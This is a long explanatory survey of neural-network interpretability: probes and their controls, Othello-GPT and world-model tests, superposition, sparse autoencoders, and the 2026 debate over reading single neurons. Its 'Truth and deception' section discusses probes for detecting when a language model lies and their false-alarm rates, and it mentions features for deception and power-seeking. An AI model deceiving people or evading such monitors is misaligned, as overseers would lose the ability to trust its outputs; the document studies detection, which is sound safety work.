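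A probe can also learn the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. The network can't have learned these made-up tags, so the probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorise the tag. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

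| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on random tags. In a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind scored higher on the random version (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3 per cent).

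Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify from that layer's vectors.

### Present or accessible

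Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object to the whole idea of measuring how much information activations contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) starts from the fact that a network computes its activations from the input. Whatever someone could work out from the activations, they could also work out from the sentence, by running the network first. In symbols,

I(T; activations) ≤ I(T; sentence)

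where T is the property and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could also recover the sentence from them. The two sides are then equal. A perfect probe would find exactly as much grammar in the activations as there is in the text, and its score would describe the language and leave the network out.

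A real probe is limited in what it can extract, so its score measures how accessible the network has made the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain the same information as the photograph, but nobody could quickly recognise a lion from them. Likewise, the pixels that go into ResNet-50 contain all the information about the image that the later layers do, yet a linear probe can get almost nothing out of them.

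Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading but point out that nobody had properly defined "accessible". They also think control tasks should not penalise memorising words, since that is part of knowing a language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring accessibility by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number is small only if a probe predicts well and is easy to specify or train.

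Their own experiments used powerful probes on BERT, a transformer that computes a new vector for each word in each sentence. The part of speech of an English word initially has 3.61 bits of uncertainty. BERT's vectors reduced this to 0.23 bits, while fastText, which has one fixed vector per word, reduced it to 0.39 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. Most words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a high probe score on this task is not evidence that the network has processed the context.

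### Picking up a different property

If two properties go together in the data, a probe trained to find one may find the other. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checks for this by first predicting the same labels from the surface of the text, usually from counts of short strings of letters or words. This gives a floor. The useful quantity is how much of the remaining gap the probe closes:

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

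The ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input, and Garg sets it to 1 for language models. With that ceiling, a score of 0.8 closes half the gap between floor and ceiling if the floor is 0.6, and none of it if the floor is 0.8.

Published probes have read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. Predictions from word and letter counts in the same conversations were 92 to 98 per cent accurate. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attribute, so a probe that only detected telltale phrases would have scored just as well. Garg concludes that we can't tell from these accuracies whether the chatbot represents anything about its users.

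When a probe might be detecting a second property instead of the intended one, researchers can also hold that second property constant. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will help the model solve a task when researchers insert it into a run that answers directly. Earlier states help more often than later ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. At the reported layers, all 50 real probes did better than their controls, so they had picked up more than position, though they could still have relied on another property that the researchers did not control for.

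### Decodable or used

Even a probe that finds the right property doesn't show that the network uses it. For example, the small network that computes |x₁ − x₂| has the hidden vector (2, 0) for the input (3, 1) and (0, 3) for (1, 4). A probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 gives 2 and −3, and the sign always shows whether x₁ or x₂ is larger. But the network's output, h₁ + h₂, doesn't depend on which is larger.

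Two kinds of experiment would reveal this. Ablation removes the component along the probe's direction:

new h = h − (w·h / w·w) w

Erasing the property turns (2, 0) into (1, 1). The probe now gives zero, but the output is still 2. Editing the property to a different value, by replacing (2, 0) with (0, 2), makes the probe indicate that the second input is larger. The output is again 2, so nothing downstream depends on the information the probe finds.

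Even if the output changes, the intended property may not be the cause. If the direction mixes that property with a correlated one, the edit will remove or alter both. An edit is stronger evidence when the researcher can predict exactly how the output should change, which is easiest in a game with fixed rules.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs flip, so a square can change colour many times in a game.

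Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model saw each game only as a list of squares, such as E3 or D6, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent of the time afterwards. To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

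They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares in every layer, only a little better than the roughly 27 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on the untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the worry that the nonlinear probe may have computed the board from a record of the moves. The high error on the untrained network is some evidence against this, but a trained network might keep a record that is easier for a probe to use.

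Li and colleagues adjusted the model's activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. A model that only matched openings to familiar continuations would have no continuations to draw on for these boards.

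A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, but never exceeded 75 per cent when the labels used black and white.

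Arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then m·t, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. On a graph, the four combinations of m and t are the corners of a square, and opposite corners have the same colour, so no straight line can separate black from white. Some of the model's attention heads also fit the new labels, because they attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

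The linear code made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream, which gave 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" vector made the model treat an occupied square as free, with 0.02 errors. They also found a direction for discs that had just been flipped. Later work summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found linear representations of the board even in models with a single layer and one attention head.

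The model's internal board doesn't account for everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has shortcuts for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves anyway. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the model seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. These experiments do much more than name what the model represents, since they let researchers predict what it will do on a board it has never encountered. They explain the computation only in part, because how the model works out which discs flip is still largely unknown.

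### Good predictions from a bad map

Legal moves are weak evidence that a model keeps track of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simplified version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

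They propose a stricter test. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow exactly the same continuations after both. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for trips in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. All of them gave valid directions for at least 96 per cent of new trips. The researchers also forced detours on the models by replacing some of their turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. The table gives percentages:

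| Training data | Next turn is legal | Linear probe finds the intersection | Same continuations after two routes to the same state | Trips completed with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100 | 91 | 10 | 6 |
| With simulated traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 4 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

The first two models score very well in the first two columns and very poorly in the last. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. Random mistakes don't explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

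The test for matching continuations is strict. A pair of routes fails if the model allows even one continuation after the first that it rejects after the second, with a probability of 1 per cent as the cut-off. The random-walk model failed half the time, yet it still completed about half its trips when three turns in four were detours. So a model that fails this test isn't always fragile, though a successful probe is clearly not enough to show that a model is robust.

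The same researchers tested Li and colleagues' Othello models. The model trained on random games passed the strict test and played nearly perfect games after forced moves. A second model, trained on about 112,000 championship games, failed to recognise most pairs of openings that lead to the same board and broke down immediately after forced moves. Yet Li and colleagues had used nonlinear probes to recover the board state from this second model with an error of only 9.4 per cent. The well-known editing results of Nanda and colleagues come from the first model, which was trained on far more games, and far stranger ones, than the second.

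*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether models use their representation of the board in new tasks. The researchers fine-tuned Othello models on small sets of made-up outputs and checked what the models then produced for other games. A model that relied on the board should give similar outputs for two games with the same position. The models almost always played legal moves, but on the new tasks they did not generalise by board position. A network can therefore use a board representation in the task it was trained on without using it in another.

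### Places and dates

Outside games, the best-known claim of this kind is that language models contain a map of the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2's activations for the names of places and historical events. The probes could estimate the places' latitudes and longitudes and the events' dates.

A place's name alone can reveal a good deal about its location, because spelling depends on language. Garg's baseline, which only counts strings of two to four letters, reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes closed 63 to 77 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1, so spelling can't explain most of what they added. For places within New York City, however, the baseline reached 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 for the model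 with 7 billion parameters and 0.36 for the one with 70 billion. Borough names and street numbers would be enough to produce those New York scores.

Co-occurrence is a stronger rival explanation than spelling for why probes for place and time succeed, because Karkada and colleagues could also read coordinates and years from plain word embeddings, which have no layers that could calculate a route or compare two dates. These probes can therefore succeed even if a model has only learned which names appear together.

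The coordinates are still in Llama-2's activations, in a form that later layers could easily use. To find out whether those layers do use them, researchers would need to edit the activations, for example by shifting a city's vector along the probe's "north" direction and seeing whether this changes the model's answers about the city's climate.

### Truth and deception

A probe for truth would be more useful than one for latitude, because it might reveal when a model's output is wrong. Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that language models represent the truth of simple statements along a line, and that a probe trained on one set of statements also works on others. Their datasets include claims about which country a city is in, comparisons of numbers, and translations from Spanish to English.

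Garg's reanalysis shows that the results depend heavily on the dataset. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, counts of letters and words predict the right label 97 to 99 per cent of the time. This is because a sentence that begins "Ninety-six is larger than" is usually true. A probe trained and tested on such statements therefore shows almost nothing about the model. For most of the other datasets, these counts do little better than guessing.

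Tests on a new kind of statement are more informative, because wording learned from one kind is little help with another:

| Training statements | Test statements | Text counts (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 49 | 97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 50 | 96–99 |

The second row also addresses a subtler confusion, between truth and word association. A probe trained only on sentences such as "Paris is in France" could learn to detect pairs that belong together, like "Paris" and "France". "Paris is not in Germany" is true although its pair doesn't match, so a probe that classifies both kinds of sentence correctly must be detecting something closer to truth.

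A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones may instead detect what most people would accept or what most texts state. In short statements about cities and vocabulary, these properties coincide with truth, so a probe trained on the true/false labels can't separate them. Statements of popular misconceptions would separate them, because common belief and truth differ there.

Deception is even harder to probe for, because a false statement is not necessarily a lie. A model may repeat a falsehood from its training data or write one because a user asked for fiction. To label an answer as deceptive, a researcher needs evidence that the model represents the correct answer and gave a different one. The simplest way to collect examples is to instruct a model to lie, but a probe could then score perfectly by detecting the instruction. The role-played conversations about users' ages and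 education had the same flaw. A convincing test would need cases where the model deceives without being told to, along with honest answers to similar prompts.

Probes need to be even more accurate when the behaviour they detect is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, and that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, it would flag 95 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct, so each one would need to be checked by some other means.

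## Whether single neurons or learned directions can be read

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought to look for. To discover what else a network represents, researchers have to divide its activations into parts without deciding in advance what the parts mean. The network's neurons are the obvious parts, but many seemed to have no single meaning, so for several years most researchers preferred directions that a second network learns from the activations. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

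### The cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception V1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The label "cat" would often be wrong for this neuron, and a reader couldn't tell from the list "cats and cars" what else might activate it.

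*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. If each neuron represented one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out that such a network would soon run out of neurons, since recognising dogs already takes subconcepts such as a dog's face. A network could get around this limit by representing concepts as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

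A layer with two dimensions can represent three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. A later layer can then read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Features present | Activation vector | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
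|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered exactly, because its dot product with each of the other two directions is −0.5 and the cut-off removes negative values. Two features that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. This interference matters more when features are common. If each feature occurs independently in 1 per cent of inputs, about one in 100 of the inputs with any feature will have more than one. If each occurs in half of all inputs, the share is four in seven.

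Someone who reads the layer's coordinates one at a time would be confused, because neither coordinate has a single meaning, even though each direction does. The first coordinate is positive for A and negative for both B and C, and the second is positive for B and negative for C.

The cut-off at zero is essential. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features that share a single dimension. Any linear readout misses at least half of each feature's variance, but a readout with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, misses almost none if the features are rare enough.

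"Polysemantic" describes what a neuron does, and "superposition" is one possible reason for it, though people often treat the terms as synonyms. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other reasons. For example, two features might have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features.

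*Complete or Sparse* (2026) works out when each neuron should have a single meaning. It assumes that the world contains many concepts, that only a few are present at a time, and that activations can't be negative. Under these assumptions, the best code gives each concept its own neuron if there are enough neurons. Otherwise, it spreads each concept over many neurons, but a method that looks for sparse combinations can still recover the concept. The theory doesn't settle which case applies to a language model, because nobody knows how many concepts the model represents.

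### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If features are overlapping directions, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns them from a large collection of activation vectors. It first turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, and so on, most of which are zero:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

It then tries to rebuild x as a sum of learned directions d₁, d₂, and so on, plus a constant vector c:

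x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts e, b, d and c to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

where the vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is a charge for every active feature, and λ sets how high the charge is. Without the factor |dᵢ|, the autoencoder could avoid the charge by making every f tiny and every direction very long.

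In the two-dimensional layer above, the vector (1, 0) equals 1·A. It also equals 2·A + 1·B + 1·C, because the three directions add up to zero. Both versions are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the version with one active feature.

The penalty also makes the estimated strength f of a feature too low. For a single feature with true strength a and a direction of length 1, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 5, a strength of 10 is estimated as 7.5, and any strength below 2.5 is estimated as 0.

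In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, with λ = 5. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle of the model. Many of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead (%) | Features left |
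|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2 | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35 | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65 | 11.7 million |

An average of fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance. One feature responded to mentions and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and also to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Other features responded to brain science, tunnels and railway lines, or more abstract things such as sarcasm and errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages.

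To check the labels, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it. They also changed features' activations and found related changes in the model's output, so the work supports some prediction for these features as well as naming them. But they had picked the features they examined most closely for having a clear meaning. They acknowledge that the dictionaries are incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features reflect the model's computation. They also found features for deception and power-seeking, and warned against reading too much into them, since a model has to represent lies to understand a story about a liar.

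### Doubts about learned dictionaries

If a dictionary lists what is in the network, training it again should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features. The other features may still describe something real, because there is more than one way to divide a subject. For example, one dictionary might have a feature for each breed of dog and another might group dogs by size. Nobody can then call either dictionary the model's own set of concepts.

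Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights contained features about as easy to describe as those from trained transformers. Even with random weights, the word "Colorado" starts out as the same vector each time it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a direction for it. The description "Colorado" would be correct without describing anything the network had learned. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

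*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with probes trained on raw activations, using 113 classification datasets. The features gave no consistent advantage, even with few examples or mislabelled data, where a good set of concepts ought to help most. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025). An ordinary linear probe detected harmful user requests better than probes on a few autoencoder features did, especially when the requests were of a new kind. The team then gave this line of research a lower priority. These comparisons favour the ordinary probe in one respect, because it is trained to find one known property, while a sparse autoencoder is meant to find properties that nobody has listed.

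Labels for features also tend to fail on new data. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), 79 per cent of randomly chosen sparse autoencoder units received a rule describing when they are active, but only 26 per cent of the sampled units had a rule that passed a test on examples not used to write it.

Two papers from 2026 partly defend the method. *Complete or Sparse* gives a mathematical reason why looking for sparse combinations should recover concepts from a layer with fewer neurons than concepts, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the features are useful for detection and editing in particular settings. Neither solves the problem that dictionaries differ between runs.

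Another response is to train a model whose neurons are easier to read. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that keeps only its strongest activations and sets the others to zero. To test how readable the neurons were, GPT-4o mini was used to write a description of each of 100 random neurons. It then used only that description to sort 20 new text examples into ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't, and was right 86.6 per cent of the time. The paper reports this as a 43 per cent improvement over an ordinary model with the same loss, which puts the ordinary model at about 61 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the descriptions of the ordinary model's neurons helped little in this test.

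### The neuron reread

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers who had described the cat-and-car neuron, changed his mind about it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay for the company Goodfire, he argues that the field misread its main examples of polysemantic neurons and superposition. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it responds to V-shaped flames too, and that rounded shapes reduce its activation.

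"V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it lets people predict responses that the old label wouldn't suggest, such as the one to a pool table. It may still be incomplete. Cat legs, which were on the original list, fit it less obviously, and HeadTopics' news item *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions a later revision of the essay, which says that the neuron does still detect cats and cars and that the V shape is their common feature.

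Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. A car feature in that circuit seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons and stored there until a later layer used it. He says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

In his account, most neurons that seem to have several meanings started with one and developed others from it, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron, described in a passage of the essay quoted by the newsletter thezvi, responded to "pr", but also to Bengali text and to long strings of characters in web addresses. The decoded strings and the translated Bengali both contained words with "pr".

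Superposition and recursive generalisation can both produce a neuron that responds to five different things. They differ in whether the first four would help someone guess the fifth. The person has to guess before seeing the fifth, because it is easy to think of a link between any two things after seeing them together.

The evidence from image networks is mixed. Cammarata says that changing Inception V1's architecture, while keeping its size and training data the same, makes 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. But in the large human study *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, newer networks seemed less interpretable than older ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that explanations of AlexNet, an early image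 classifier, are less complete and harder to understand when they are based on neurons rather than principal components.

The argument also applies only to neurons. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so some overlap there is unavoidable.

### Why 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent don't compare

The essay draws on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

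A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent language models, each neuron calculates two dot products with the input, g·x and u·x, and multiplies them after passing the first through a nonlinearity:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first factor acts as a gate. If g·x is 3, this factor is 2.86, and the neuron's activation is 5.7 when u·x is 2 and −5.7 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −3, the factor is only −0.14, and the neuron contributes little for either value of u·x. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions and often have different meanings.

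News reports compared the 90 per cent with a much lower figure from Cammarata's earlier work at OpenAI. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL from examples of text that activated it. GPT-4 then used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on every token of other texts. The score was the correlation between the estimated and real activations. Only 1.7 per cent of neurons scored above 0.7, the level at which the estimates explain about half of the variance in the real activations.

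| | 2023 study | New audit of the old model | Qwen3-32B audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What the researchers counted | Neurons | Neurons | Poles |
| What a neuron or pole had to do | Have a description that predicts activations token by token | Have one main meaning | Have one main job |
| Share | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

The middle column comes from the Hindustan Times, which reports that Cammarata went back to a random sample of 500 neurons in the old model. Since the model is the same, the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a different question, not from newer networks being cleaner. The 2023 figure is a fairly strict measure of prediction, while the newer ones are judgements about how many meanings a neuron has, which is a form of naming. Counting each pole separately also raises the percentage, because a neuron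 with one meaning at each pole would otherwise count as having two.

The answer also depends on how strong an activation has to be before it counts. The strong activations of a "Titanic" neuron concern the ship, but the weak ones include other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says that the share changes with this threshold and with what one counts as a single thing, and he considers the exact number unimportant. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to this looseness. He told reporters that the work was interesting but not a significant update, and, according to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Because the two men count meanings differently, counting can't settle their disagreement, but testing predictions based on the descriptions can, at least in part.

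### Testing descriptions of neurons

In November, colleagues of Cammarata's at Goodfire published such tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs called experts and a router selects a few of them for each token.

Their first test measured how many neurons matter at a time. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. They left the shared expert, which processes every token, unchanged. The loss rose by 2.9 per cent. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. The neurons that remain change from token to token, so nobody could permanently delete the other 92.2 per cent. The result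 reduces the number of activations that someone would have to read, but it doesn't show what any neuron means.

Next, the researchers sorted each neuron's activity into modes, according to which other parts of the model drive it and which parts use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping activity by function avoids some arguments about what counts as one concept, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons remain polysemantic.

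Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Three tests of these descriptions followed:

- A judge model received a description and had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. It was right 95 per cent of the time.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73 per cent of the damage done by ablating the neuron.
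- A model wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The 95 per cent figure is the easiest of these to overrate. If a neuron responds only to towns in Colorado, the description "Colorado" is too broad, but it would still distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text almost perfectly. Passages about Colorado's rivers would be a harder test, because they fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

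The simulation is more demanding because it has to get the strength right on individual tokens and measures an effect on the network. Its 73 per cent is a share of the repairable damage. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair would lower it by 0.008. A repair of 73 per cent then removes about 0.0058, or 58 per cent of the total damage. The figure also covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3 per cent of their range, so this leaves out less than it might seem, but weak activations of many neurons could still add up.

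If text written to fit a neuron's description strongly activates the neuron, that confirms the description captures what excites it. Like the synthetic images for image networks, this test doesn't show how the neuron behaves on ordinary inputs.

Together, these tests support prediction for the strong activations of neurons in one model, and the essay's 90 per cent supports considerably less. The tests don't explain a computation, and a neuron whose description scores well can still have more than one meaning. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into subunits, gives examples from a small Gemma model. One neuron responded to both web-page styling and conversation, and its description scored 0.64. Another responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and its description scored 0.93.

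The choice of test texts matters too. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that descriptions are most needed for situations nobody has seen before, and asks how they would do on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), and on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A label based on ordinary documents may well fail to describe what a neuron does on such inputs. The blogger suggests that an explanation should at least help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would.

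### Larger models need more neurons per token

A group called inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep on every token for its loss to rise by at most 2.9 per cent. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on each token. The table shows the smallest and largest model of each dense family.

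| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needs about 20 times as many per token, or about 286,000. Reading those at one second each would take 79 hours for a single token.

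inneratom-ai also rechecked Goodfire's model. Counting the shared expert, it keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8 per cent that the headline figure implies. The rule is somewhat wasteful, however. When they ranked all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, 12 per cent were enough.

Mixture-of-experts models may look easier to read than they are for another reason. The router sends each expert only some tokens, so an expert's neurons seem selective partly because they never receive the rest. In two of these models, the researchers sorted the tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router. They haven't tried this on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

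The study measures how many neurons have to stay active. It doesn't show that individual neurons are hard to understand, and it doesn't test the 90 per cent claim. But its result means that someone with perfect descriptions of all the neurons would still have to combine hundreds of thousands of them for every word.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions of neurons are based on what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons' outputs instead, using the J-lens, a tool that translates vectors inside a model into words. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

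One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a question about password-cracking software and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have nothing obvious in common, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't reveal a connection. The connection is clear from the neuron's output, which adds "John" in both cases. The software is called John the Ripper, and the author of the Gospel is John.

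Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't count neurons that add one concept in one context and a different one in another, so it can't be compared with the 90 per cent for poles either. It does ease a practical worry, because a neuron that always added two unrelated concepts together would be impossible to use for a targeted edit.

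The researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable. Because the researchers intervened on the model as well as naming neurons, their results support predictions about how a neuron affects the output.

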